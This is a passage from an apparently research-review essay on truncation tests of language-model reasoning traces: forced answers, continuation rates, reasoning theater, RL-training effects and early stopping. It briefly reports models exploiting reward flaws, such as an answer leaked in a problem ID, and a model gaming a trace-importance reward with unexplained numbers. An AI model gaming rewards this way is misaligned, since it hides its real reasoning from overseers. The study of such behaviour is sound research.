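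The model seems to make up for the reasoning the cut removed. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's MATH-500 traces, the rate was low when the cut removed less than a fifth of the reasoning and about 40% when it removed more than nine-tenths. Across 168 traces with a second marker, the amount of text before that marker correlated at 0.67 with the amount of reasoning removed. Words such as "wait" appeared almost entirely before the second marker.

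Koh and colleagues suspected that the models gave too little attention to the inserted marker. Attention sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. When they increased the attention that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave to the marker, the rate of second markers fell from 16.3% to 3.8% with one stopping method. Increasing attention to nearby tokens did not help. But among the MATH-500 answers that had originally contained a second marker, increasing attention to the inserted marker lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. Some of the original correct answers had depended on reasoning that a truncation curve would not have counted.

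For QwQ-32B, the problem is worst at the left end of the curve. When Koh and colleagues gave the model an empty thinking block, 60.3% of its answers contained a second marker, and the answers averaged 4,794 tokens, almost as long as its normal traces. They therefore can't usefully be treated as answers given without reasoning.

A stricter cue prevents most of this. Opening an answer box directly after the marker reduced R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's rate from 16.3% to 1.6% and its average answer from 1,252 tokens to 136. Most truncation studies use a cue like this and allow only a short reply, so uncounted reasoning probably has little effect on their curves. But a strict cue also makes the model fill the box with whatever number is available, such as an intermediate value. Loosening the cue to avoid this allows the uncounted reasoning again.

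### The direction of each error

A low forced curve can understate what the model has worked out. The cue may turn a correct partial result into a wrong final answer, or the model may repeat a number it was about to reject. These errors should be most common in mathematics, where traces contain many intermediate numbers. The continuation rate can overstate the model's progress, because it can be high before the model has worked out anything. The model's actual progress at the cut could lie anywhere between the two rates, which are 22% and 92% for gpt-oss-120b on MATH-500.

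Correct guesses can raise a forced-answer curve. The cue gives the model no way to decline, so the model answers even when it has little basis for an answer. Wang and Zhu found that 9% to 16% of forced answers were correct even on problems the model had failed in all four full attempts. Guessing must raise the curve more on multiple-choice tests.

A forced answer can also be correct because the model worked it out when the cue arrived. Boppana and colleagues note that the model runs a few forward passes between the cut and the answer, and can use them to combine information from the earlier text. A match then shows that the model could easily reach the answer at the cut, but not that it had already settled on it.

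These errors are probably smaller where an answer takes little calculation. Sarfati and colleagues call forced answering a near-exact proxy for their forecasting model's own answer and confidence, at a fiftieth of the compute or less. That description fits the confidence, but the answers matched only 67% of the time. Forecasting doesn't involve the half-finished sums that cause wrong forced answers in mathematics, so a mismatch is more likely to be a real change of answer.

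## Instruction-tuned, distilled and reinforcement-learned models compared

The errors in forced answers may also depend on how developers trained the model, which makes it harder to tell whether models trained to reason settle on their answers later than models trained to follow instructions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared these types of model directly and found that reinforcement-learned models changed their first answer about as often as instruction-tuned ones, while distilled models changed theirs far more often.

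### Eight models on five datasets

The tests covered three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Llama-8B-Instruct), two reinforcement-learned models (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B) and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B).

All five datasets were multiple choice. CSQA tests everyday knowledge, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, MuSR sets puzzles inside long stories, LSAT comes from the American law school admission test, and GPQA has science questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mostly chose datasets on which earlier work had found little benefit from written reasoning, so their results may not carry over to mathematics.

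At each cut, they read the model's score for each option letter and converted the scores into a probability for the letter that the model picked after its full trace:

cᵢ = exp(z_f) / Σ exp(z_k)

Here z_f is the score of that final letter after step i, and the sum runs over all the option letters. Suppose the scores for A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the model's final answer is A. Then c is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1 + 1) = 0.61. If the trace only justifies an answer that is already fixed, c should start high and barely change.

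Averaged over models and datasets, instruction-tuned models gave a different answer after the full trace than before it in 25% of cases, reinforcement-learned models in 24% and distilled models in 65%. The instruction-tuned models always took the most probable token, while the others sampled, which could have added a few random changes. But sampling cannot explain the high figure for distilled models, because the reinforcement-learned models sampled with the same settings.

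The curves mostly match these rates. Instruction-tuned models and Qwen3-32B had flat curves on most datasets. QwQ-32B's confidence moved more, and the distilled models' curves often had the late jump. On GPQA, the curves of the instruction-tuned models and Qwen3-32B were less flat, as we would expect on harder questions.

### Similar change rates, different results

The table gives accuracy before and after reasoning for the four models with 32 billion parameters.

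| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen3-32B | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 87% → 86% | 85% → 84% | 84% → 87% | 19% → 86% |
| StrategyQA | 69% → 78% | 71% → 78% | 73% → 81% | 47% → 78% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 58% → 56% | 55% → 72% | 61% → 75% | 22% → 89% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 64% → 64% | 61% → 66% | 65% → 71% | 61% → 69% |
| MuSR, object placement | 53% → 56% | 47% → 54% | 46% → 50% | 53% → 54% |
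| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 34% → 36% | 32% → 89% | 40% → 93% | 37% → 80% |
| LSAT, logical reasoning | 85% → 83% | 85% → 91% | 86% → 92% | 79% → 85% |
| LSAT, reading comprehension | 87% → 82% | 86% → 89% | 85% → 90% | 86% → 86% |
| GPQA | 36% → 47% | 42% → 63% | 40% → 64% | 38% → 61% |

Across the nine tests, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 points in the three instruction-tuned models and 13.6 points in the two reinforcement-learned ones. Since both groups changed about a quarter of their answers, the reinforcement-learned models must have made better changes. If 24 answers in 100 change and accuracy rises by 13.6 points, at least 13.6 of the changes are corrections, or 57%. If 25 change and accuracy rises by 0.6 points, at most 12.8 are corrections, or 51%. (This assumes that the reported change rates also weight the nine tests equally.)

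The 24% average also includes one test on which reinforcement-learned models changed most of their answers. This test, analytical reasoning, consists of logic puzzles such as ordering people under a list of rules. Qwen3-32B gained 57 percentage points on it and QwQ-32B gained 53, so at least that share of their answers changed. If all nine tests are weighted equally, the change rate on the other eight averaged at most about 20%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct started at a similar level on these puzzles but gained only two points. Its reasoning failed where the other two models' longer traces succeeded, so a low change rate need not mean that a model had the right answer from the start.

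### Did the distilled models have a first answer?

Judging by the table, much of the 65% figure seems to arise because the cue often failed to get an answer that reflected what the model could do. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that distilled models begin without an answer and work one out in the trace.

Without reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 19% on CSQA, where guessing among five options gives 20%. It scored 47% on yes-or-no questions and 22% on team allocation, where guessing gives 33%, but 86% on reading comprehension and 79% on logical reasoning. A model that can answer these law school questions directly is unlikely to have lost its everyday knowledge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-32B as the distilled model's base, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base, scored 87% on CSQA.

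On the other six tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started at about the same level as the reinforcement-learned models and gained an average of 13.5 points from reasoning, compared with about 16 for each of them. At this size, the distilled model's greater reliance on its trace therefore comes almost entirely from three tests with implausibly bad first answers.

The two smaller distilled models scored near chance on every test when they answered without reasoning. R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 17% on reading comprehension, compared with 71% for Llama-8B-Instruct. The smaller distilled models' high change rates are therefore hard to interpret, since almost any sensible reasoning would replace a random first answer.

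The confidence formula can hide this failure because it uses only the probabilities of the option letters. Suppose that after the cue the model gives 97% probability to a word that opens a line of reasoning, 2% to B and 1% to the other letters combined. The formula gives 67% confidence in B, although the model would most likely have started reasoning instead of giving a letter. A distilled model has learned to imitate answers that follow a long trace, so it may well respond this way when the trace is missing.

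Lewis-Lim and colleagues point instead to higher starting uncertainty. They measured it with normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has an equal share. On CSQA, distilled models started at 0.59, instruction-tuned models at 0.14 and reinforcement-learned models at 0.13.

On StrategyQA, however, the distilled models started out more confident than the reinforcement-learned models, with an entropy of 0.46 against 0.72, so uncertainty does not explain the results there. With two options, an entropy of 0.46 is roughly that of a 90/10 split. The distilled models favoured one answer that strongly on average, yet were right 47% or 48% of the time. This looks more like a fixed preference for one option, as in the smallest Pythia models, than doubt about the question.

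A similar objection applies to the late jump, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest shows that the entire trace was necessary. Even a model that responds badly to the cue can copy the answer once the last step has stated it. Boppana and colleagues' probes could often predict R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's answer well before the end of the trace, which is also evidence that the jump does not mark when the model reaches its answer.

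### What in the training could explain the difference

Lewis-Lim and colleagues propose two causes in the training. Distilled models may have learned general reasoning procedures from DeepSeek-R1's traces and apply those procedures to everyday questions too. They also had no later training on human preferences, so they could use the trace to work out an answer, with less pressure to write reasoning that people like.

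The documentation for Qwen3 allows a partial check of the preference explanation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, describe four stages of further training for Qwen3-32B:

1. The model learned from a small set of long traces.
2. Reinforcement learning followed, on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
3. The developers mixed in examples of answering without thinking.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task and included rewards based on human preferences.

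Before the final training stage, Qwen3-32B scored 86.7% on MMLU-Redux and 50.4% on GPQA-Diamond with thinking off. Afterwards it scored 85.7% and 54.6%. Preference rewards therefore can't be the main reason it answers well without thinking.

The third stage is a more likely reason. Its direct-answer examples contained an empty thinking block, which many experimenters also insert to get an answer without reasoning. Qwen3-32B had therefore been trained on the task it faces at the zero-reasoning end of its truncation curve. Yang and colleagues report that the model could then also answer from unfinished thinking, although they had not trained it to do so. This probably makes its forced answers more reliable than a distilled model's, and its flat curves easier to trust.

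Such practice does not seem essential, though. QwQ-32B has no separate non-thinking mode, yet its first answers were slightly more accurate than Qwen3-32B's, averaging 64% against 63% over the nine tests. Lewis-Lim and colleagues note, however, that QwQ-32B's full training details are not public.

Even models with both thinking and non-thinking modes are sensitive to the prompt. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested recent models that answer questions about images and video, both in thinking mode with an empty thought and with thinking switched off. In Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma models, where the two prompts differ by an extra line or flag, accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the empty thought. Using the empty thought as the no-reasoning baseline would slightly overstate how much the trace contributes.

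Distillation alone does not seem to deprive a model of a usable first answer either. Qwen3-4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B are all distilled from larger Qwen3 models, according to Yang and colleagues. On most multiple-choice questions in Datta and colleagues' experiments, these four models kept the answer they had given without reasoning. The questions and cues differed from those of Lewis-Lim and colleagues, but the distillation also differed, because the larger Qwen3 models supplied examples both with and without thinking. The examples used for distillation may matter more than distillation itself.

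Distilled models may also settle later because they skipped ordinary instruction tuning. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) compared six base models, which had only been pretrained on text, with their instruction-tuned versions. They sampled 16 free continuations every 16 tokens and found the point after which the same answer always appeared in at least 80% of them. The instruction-tuned versions reached this point earlier and changed their most common answer less often.

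DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from a base model, so part of its difference from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could come from a lack of instruction tuning. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues capped traces at 600 tokens and call the comparison descriptive. They also list a 7-billion-parameter R1 distilled model as trained with reinforcement learning, whereas *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) classes it as distilled. Studies that group models by training can therefore disagree partly because they classify the same model differently.

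### One model with thinking on and off

Comparing one model with thinking on and off avoids most of these differences in training. Wang and Zhu did this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. With thinking off, the models still wrote out steps before answering, much as an instruction-tuned model would, but the traces were about a quarter as long as with thinking on.

Their measure uses free continuations instead of forced answers. An answer counts as recoverable at the first cut where enough of eight continuations end in the correct answer. The token counts below are the average fraction times the average trace length, so they are approximate.

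| Model and benchmark | Trace length, thinking on | Recoverable after | Trace length, thinking off | Recoverable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 2,878 tokens | 25%, about 720 tokens | 698 tokens | 39%, about 270 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 2,881 tokens | 27%, about 780 tokens | 696 tokens | 48%, about 330 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 6,192 tokens | 33%, about 2,040 tokens | 1,448 tokens | 34%, about 490 tokens |
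| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 6,884 tokens | 37%, about 2,550 tokens | 1,601 tokens | 38%, about 610 tokens |

On MATH-500, with thinking on, the answer becomes recoverable after more tokens but at a smaller fraction of the trace. Thinking adds about 2,180 tokens to Qwen3-32B's average trace, roughly 450 before the answer is recoverable and 1,730 after. The fraction falls because the model writes so much more after that point.

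Like Scalena and colleagues' boundaries, the fraction is therefore a poor measure of whether thinking delays an answer, but it is useful for estimating how much of a trace could be cut. Wang and Zhu say that thinking models commit earlier, but this is true only of the fraction, and only on MATH-500. The fractions were almost equal on GPQA-Diamond and within two points on HumanEval.

The modes also differ after the recoverable point. The model's uncertainty about each next token rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level with thinking on, and fell to between 0.70 and 0.87 times that level with thinking off. This would fit the model trying other approaches when thinking is on and finishing its solution when thinking is off.

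Several details of Wang and Zhu's method affect the comparison. They required six correct continuations out of eight with thinking on but seven with it off, which makes the answer appear later with thinking off. They also made no cut before 10% of the trace, or about 290 tokens with thinking on and 70 with it off, so the earliest point at which they could detect an answer is later in tokens with thinking on. Continuations succeeded so early in their finer test with thinking on that the 720-token figure may be much too high. They ran no equally fine test with thinking off.

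Wang and Zhu's accuracy figures raise a further doubt. In their tests, Qwen3-32B solved 82% of MATH-500 problems with thinking on and 91% with it off, whereas Yang and colleagues report 97.2% and 88.6%. A limit on output length could plausibly explain the difference. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B limited to 256 tokens solved 18.0% of GSM8K problems with thinking on and 87.5% with it off, and 98.6% of the thinking responses hit the limit. If a limit also cut off Wang and Zhu's longest traces, the true average length with thinking on is above 2,878 tokens, and the 25% figure is based partly on unfinished traces.

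Free continuations also favour thinking mode, because it gives the model more room to solve the problem again. Wang and Zhu's forced answers don't give thinking mode this advantage, and they agree better with the token counts. When Qwen3-32B was forced to answer after 10% of its trace on GPQA-Diamond, it was correct 34% of the time with thinking on and 40% with it off, although the truncated thinking trace was about 620 tokens long and the non-thinking one about 145. On MATH-500, thinking mode was slightly ahead at the same cut, with 34% against 29%, but it had used four times as many tokens.

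## What reinforcement learning changes within one model

Qwen3-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B differ in their training data and in the traces they learned from, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Several groups have instead tested checkpoints (saved copies) of a single model from before and after reinforcement learning.

Most of them used GRPO. The model writes several attempts at the same question, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens of better-than-average attempts more likely and the tokens of worse ones less likely. The reward depends only on the answer, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to use its trace.

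### A score for how much the trace matters

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of exercises that a program can mark. The tasks include rotating matrices, solving small Sudoku grids and finding points in triangles. The model trained on 20,000 examples of each task and could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

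To measure the effect of the trace, they cut it after every token and recorded the probability of the answer that the model gave at the end. If pₖ is that probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after all T tokens, then

causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the full-trace answer and anything else, so

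JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The divergence is 0 bits when the probabilities are equal and 1 bit when one is 0 and the other is 1. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.5 at some cut and 0.9 after the full trace. The entropies H of these probabilities are 1 and 0.469 bits, which average 0.735. Their midpoint, 0.7, has an entropy of 0.881 bits, so that cut contributes 0.881 − 0.735, or about 0.15 bits.

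Like the area over the truncation curve, the score is high when the answer emerges late. It also reflects changes that an agreement curve doesn't show, such as option C's rise from 30% to 95% in the earlier example. A cut at 30% in that example contributes 0.37 bits.

The score can be low even when the probability rises substantially during a trace. If the probability stays at 0.5 for the first half and at 0.9 for the rest, the score is only 0.07.

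### Forty tasks

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Tasks that started low tended to end low (rank correlation 0.40).

When the final score is close to zero, the trace does little. Yu and colleagues conclude that in these cases the model has in effect chosen its answer before it starts to reason. But the score can also be zero when the model hasn't chosen an answer, for example if it gives its answer a 30% chance at both the start and the end.

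A second experiment gives better evidence that the traces were dispensable. The researchers trained the model again on the same tasks, this time to answer immediately. They also measured whether another model could work out the answer from the trace without seeing the question. On tasks where both this measure and causal importance had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason finished 5.3 points less accurate, on average, than the one trained to answer immediately. On the other tasks, it finished 18 points more accurate.

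Some of the traces had very little in them. On the small Sudoku grids, the trained model restated the rules, said it would deduce the missing numbers, and then answered. Llama-3.2-3B, which went through the same training, ended up copying the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its prompt when it was given a logic puzzle called Futoshiki.

The score rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Across all tasks, the gain in accuracy was barely related to the change in causal importance (a rank correlation of 0.17, not statistically significant). A model can evidently get better at a task by learning a shortcut that skips the written steps. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a similar truncation measure to detect models that exploit a flaw in the reward, such as an answer leaked in the problem's ID, because these models can earn the reward after only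 a small part of the trace.

### Two ways to raise the score

The researchers then took eight tasks with scores near zero and, before the reinforcement learning, gave Qwen2.5-3B examples of good reasoning written by the stronger model o3-mini. Qwen2.5-3B learned to reproduce the traces but not the final answers.

Without examples, causal importance fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning. With 2 or 8 examples, it ended between roughly 0.18 and 0.28, and with 64 or 512, it reached about 0.4. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples but reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets.

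A low score on its own therefore doesn't show that a task needs no reasoning. The model did as well without reasoning as with the reasoning it had learned to write, but it got most of these problems wrong either way. Written steps could have helped, but rewards for correct answers hadn't led the model to discover them.

The other remedy was to add the causal importance score to the reward. To save compute, the researchers calculated it from cuts at every tenth of the trace. The score rose, and the traces became easier for another model to follow. The model improved more slowly at first, but its final accuracy stayed about the same, including in three more runs with different random seeds.

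A model can also earn this reward without reasoning any better, by keeping the answer unpredictable until late in the trace. Yu and colleagues say that the rewarded traces contain more real intermediate steps, and many of their examples do. But in one example, the task was to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, and the rewarded model filled two lists with unexplained numbers, mostly in the hundreds. It then answered 557, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier text.

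### Addition at three stages of training

Dalton's U-shaped curves come from three checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers have published every stage of its training. The model learned first from example responses, then from preferences between responses, and finally through reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

The truncation test used 77 addition problems with four or six digits. Forced accuracy was U-shaped regardless of which checkpoint wrote the trace and which one answered from it, so reinforcement learning did not remove the dip.

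Correct answers also became stable late at every stage. Depending on the pair of checkpoints, the share of stably correct answers was 0% to 18.8% halfway through the trace, 0% to 44.4% at 80% of it, and 40.0% to 84.4% at the end. The final figures are well below 100% partly because Dalton kept traces that ended in a wrong answer.

A separate test on 100 easier problems, with two or four digits, shows how deep the dip can be. It used only two checkpoints: the supervised one from the end of the first stage and the reinforcement-learned one.

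| Checkpoint answering | Trace written by | No reasoning | After two-thirds | After the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Supervised | 99% | 19% | 89% |
| Supervised | Reinforcement-learned | 99% | 22% | 96% |
| Reinforcement-learned | Supervised | 98% | 20% | 91% |
| Reinforcement-learned | Reinforcement-learned | 98% | 17% | 95% |

Even a dip this deep doesn't necessarily mean that the model can no longer produce the answer, since the two numbers are still in the prompt and it can add them without help. But Dalton's probes give little evidence that the model also retains the information needed for the answer internally. Two-thirds of the way through the trace, the probes correctly identified whether a column received a carry 57.2% of the time in the supervised checkpoint and 60.8% in the reinforcement-learned one, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the more common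 case.

Reinforcement learning seems to have changed the traces the model wrote more than how it used the traces it read. Compared with complete traces from the supervised checkpoint, those from the reinforcement-learned checkpoint raised accuracy by 7 points when the supervised checkpoint read them and by 4 points when the reinforcement-learned checkpoint did. The difference between the two gains was within the margin of error.

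Both checkpoints also relied on the traces they were given. Each was given ten traces in which the supervised checkpoint had reached a wrong answer, on problems that both checkpoints could solve without reasoning. The supervised checkpoint repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the reinforcement-learned one did so seven times.

In another experiment, Dalton blocked the model's attention to two neighbouring statements, one that worked out a carry and one that used it, and let the model continue. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 57.1% in the supervised checkpoint and from 92.9% to 53.6% in the one trained with reinforcement learning. Blocking a random pair of statements lowered accuracy only to 89.3% in the supervised checkpoint and 78.6% in the other. Both checkpoints relied on the written carries, even though they could often do addition without writing anything.

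These experiments don't test a model trained for long thinking. Olmo-3 has a Think version, but its output grew so quickly with the number of digits that Dalton used the Instruct version, which its developers had trained to be brief. After reinforcement learning, even this version often failed to stop. The final checkpoint finished both a direct answer and a reasoned one on only 63 of 128 six-digit problems, compared with 127 for the supervised checkpoint. The truncation test needs complete traces, so it leaves out the problems on which the final checkpoint failed to stop. The training stages also used different data, so the differences between checkpoints may not come from the type of training.

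### Why text after the answer grows

On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning tends to lengthen traces, including the part after the answer has appeared. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for correct answers and correct format. They located the earliest sentence in each trace at which a program could extract the right answer. As training went on, words associated with checking became more common both before and after that sentence.

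They attribute the later checking to how GRPO assigns credit. Suppose a model reaches the right answer after 600 tokens and then uses another 400 to confirm it. All 1,000 tokens belong to a successful attempt, so training reinforces the confirmation along with the solution. This would make confirmation more common if successful attempts contain more of it than failed ones, and in this run correct attempts did repeat their final answer more often than incorrect attempts at the same question.

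Wei and colleagues tested the explanation by editing traces during training. They cut a trace soon after the right answer appeared, had the model finish from there, and gave the edited version a higher reward than the original if its answer was still correct. Three Qwen3 models trained this way used 22% to 28% fewer thinking tokens than before, averaged over five benchmarks. Accuracy rose slightly in the two smaller models and fell by one point in the 30-billion-parameter model. On the competition problems they analysed, most of the reduction was in the part of the trace after the first correct answer.

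Ordinary GRPO on the same data left the models' traces at 91% to 98% of their original length, so it doesn't always make traces longer. These models had already been through reasoning training, and their traces may have had less room to grow than those of a base model.

### Filtering out traces that continue after the answer

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, built a truncation test into the training itself. They forced an answer after each step of a trace and took the first step at which it was correct as the commitment point, c. In a trace of T steps, the share of text that they call reasoning theater is

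(T − c) / (T − 1)

A ten-step trace whose forced answer is first correct after step 4 has a share of 6/9, or 67%.

This definition uses the first match instead of the stable point, and it compares the forced answer with the correct answer instead of the model's own full-trace answer. If the final answer in trace 4 of the earlier table was correct, everything after the 25% cut would count as theater, including the part where the forced answer was wrong again. A lucky early guess on a multiple-choice question would also make the rest of the trace count as theater, while no part of a trace that settles immediately on a wrong answer would count.

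Parekh and Goyal say that their definition does not count self-correction as theater. In one problem, the forced answer was 1,200 feet until the model subtracted a dragon's reach of 1,000 feet and got the correct 200, and only the text after the subtraction counted as theater. Their claim holds when a model moves from a wrong answer to the right one, but not when it finds the right answer, loses it and has to recover it.

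Forcing an answer after every step would slow reinforcement learning, so a probe was trained beforehand using forced answers. It learned to use the original model's activations to recognise steps after the commitment point. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of that model processed each new trace and the probe scored it. Traces with a high average score received no reward, even if they were correct.

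They tried this on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and compared the results with those from ordinary GRPO on the same data. The table gives the share of traces that the probe flagged as theater. For tool use, it gives the average share of a trace's planning blocks that were flagged.

| Benchmark | Test problems | Flagged, ordinary | Flagged, filtered | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, filtered |
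|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500 | 0.6% | 0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 131 | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 68 | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 500 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal summarise this as an 11% to 100% reduction in theater. The 100% is a drop from three traces to none on GSM8K, and the 50% on MMLU-Redux is a drop from eight to four. The confidence intervals for tool use overlap. Only the programming result, a drop from 35 traces to 10, is large enough to be good evidence of a reduction.

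That result came with slightly lower accuracy at the end of training, 24 problems solved instead of 28, though the difference could easily be chance. The paper's main table instead gives the highest accuracy reached during training, where the filtered model was ahead, 37% to 30%. Each condition had only one training run.

The filter did more than favour short traces. When Parekh and Goyal penalised length instead of filtering on the programming problems, the traces became shorter than the filtered ones, but the share of them that was flagged rose to 37.4%.

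Since the same probe shaped the training and measured the outcome, the independent checks matter more. GPT-4.1, which was not given the probe's scores, rated 49% of ordinary programming traces as faithful and 73% of filtered ones. When a judge compared traces in pairs, it found more padding in the ordinary one 57% of the time on programming and 71% on GSM8K. The second figure is surprising, because the probe had flagged hardly any GSM8K traces. The judge and the probe must be detecting different things, and a low flagged rate doesn't mean the traces contain little surplus text.

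Parekh and Goyal also found that programming traces with high theater scores were correct about 33% of the time, compared with 9% for those with low scores. They call theater a ritual of confidence that the model performs when it already knows the solution. Much of the link between theater and correctness follows from the definition, since a trace must produce a correct forced answer for any of it to count as theater.

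### Which tasks and which models

Rewarding a model for correct answers evidently has no fixed effect on how much its traces matter. The small Qwen model learned to write traces it barely used on many puzzles, while a slightly larger one learned to check its mathematics more, before and after reaching the answer. Extra training signals, such as example traces or a filter, changed the traces in ways that the answer reward alone did not.

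The task probably explains much of the variation. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, report that the answer's dependence on the written reasoning consistently increases during reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict the ReasoningGym results. Their experiments included Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained with GRPO for up to 2,000 steps, but on mathematics problems.

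When Yu and colleagues trained the same model on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, causal importance also rose, from 0.23 to 0.51, and accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. That gain is 45 points, so the 50-point mark from the puzzles is only a rough guide. The eight tasks with scores near zero were mostly matrix operations, bit counting and logic puzzles. Mathematics is much more common in training data than these tasks, so the model may have started with a better idea of which steps to write.

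The two groups also used different tests. Fu and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when they replaced the reasoning with random reasoning, whereas truncation only removes text. A model may be easily misled by altered reasoning and still answer well without its trace, as the question-decomposition experiments showed in 2023.

Model size also matters, though the evidence is limited. In the ReasoningGym experiments, most tasks ended with low causal importance in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a 7-billion-parameter model, some tasks still ended near zero, but the traces generally became clearer and easier for another model to follow. The studies by Dalton and by Parekh and Goyal used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of these training experiments had 30 billion.

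Large reasoning models are also trained on many kinds of problem together and are allowed much longer traces. A small model trained on a single puzzle 20,000 times is unusually likely to find a shortcut, so the ReasoningGym results may overstate how often reinforcement learning leaves a larger model with a trace it doesn't need.

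## What happens when the model is stopped once its answer is stable

If the text that a model writes after its answer has settled is surplus, stopping the model at its stable point should cost nothing.

By definition, a model stopped at its stable point gives the same answer as its full trace, so this agreement isn't evidence that stopping early is safe. The stable point can only be identified from the full trace, whereas a practical stopping rule has to use the trace so far. In the earlier five-trace example, suppose the mismatches in trace 5 were all the same wrong answer. Halfway through, traces 1 and 5 would each have produced one answer three times in a row. A rule that stops after three matching answers would stop both, keeping the final answer of trace 1 but losing that of trace 5.

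Some results use the answer key as well as hindsight. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) cut R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's traces for the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME at several points. They report that stopping each trace at its earliest correct answer would improve accuracy by 11% and save 40% of the computation. Accuracy should rise when the best of several answers to each problem is the one that counts, but no stopping rule can choose this way without knowing the correct answer.

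### Cutting every trace at the same point

The simplest rule keeps a fixed share of every trace. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* tested this with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500. Of the problems the model had solved with its full trace, it still solved over 90% from the first 75% of the trace, about three-quarters from the first half, and nearly half from the first quarter. The paper concludes that later steps contribute little to correctness. I doubt that, since the model lost about one in four of its correct answers without the second half, although some wrong answers also became right.

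How many correct answers the model loses depends on the questions. When Yang and colleagues kept only a fifth of the reasoning steps, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B retained 60.8% of its correct answers on MATH-500 and 35.1% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing would retain about 25%.

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped the model at fixed token counts instead. They tested Qwen3-14B on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The model scored 50.4% without reasoning, 60.0% when stopped at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192, compared with 76.8% for complete traces. Traces that ended before the limit kept their own answers. In a related run, half the traces ended within 1,083 tokens, so most had probably finished by 2,048. The six-point gap between stopping at 2,048 tokens and complete traces must therefore come from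 the minority that were still going.

A short trace that the model completes also gives more accurate answers than a long one cut to the same length. In the gpt-oss models, which have adjustable reasoning effort, Carlon and colleagues found that completed low- or medium-effort traces gave answers 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort traces cut at the same length.

Partial reasoning may be worse than none. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on mathematics, limiting each model to between 10% and 70% of the tokens it normally used. At the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with reasoning and 53% when told to answer directly. At the 10% limit, Gemini scored 17% with reasoning and 67% without it, but Grok still scored 83% with reasoning.

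Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads the models. But they describe a token limit without a forced answer at the cutoff, so a trace that ran out of tokens may have been marked wrong only because it contained no answer. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek scored 0% at the tightest limit, which looks more like missing answers than misleading reasoning. The results give reason for caution about tight token limits, but they don't show what the models would have answered if forced to.

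### Letting a probe choose the moment

A better rule would choose the stopping point separately for each trace. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to recognise, from the model's activations after each sentence, whether the forced answer had changed for the last time. Generation stops when the probe's score first passes a threshold. They report that this saves about 500 tokens per query in Qwen3-4B and lowers accuracy by less than 2%.

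The table compares the version of the probe trained on all their tasks with the hindsight savings estimated earlier from the same model's traces.

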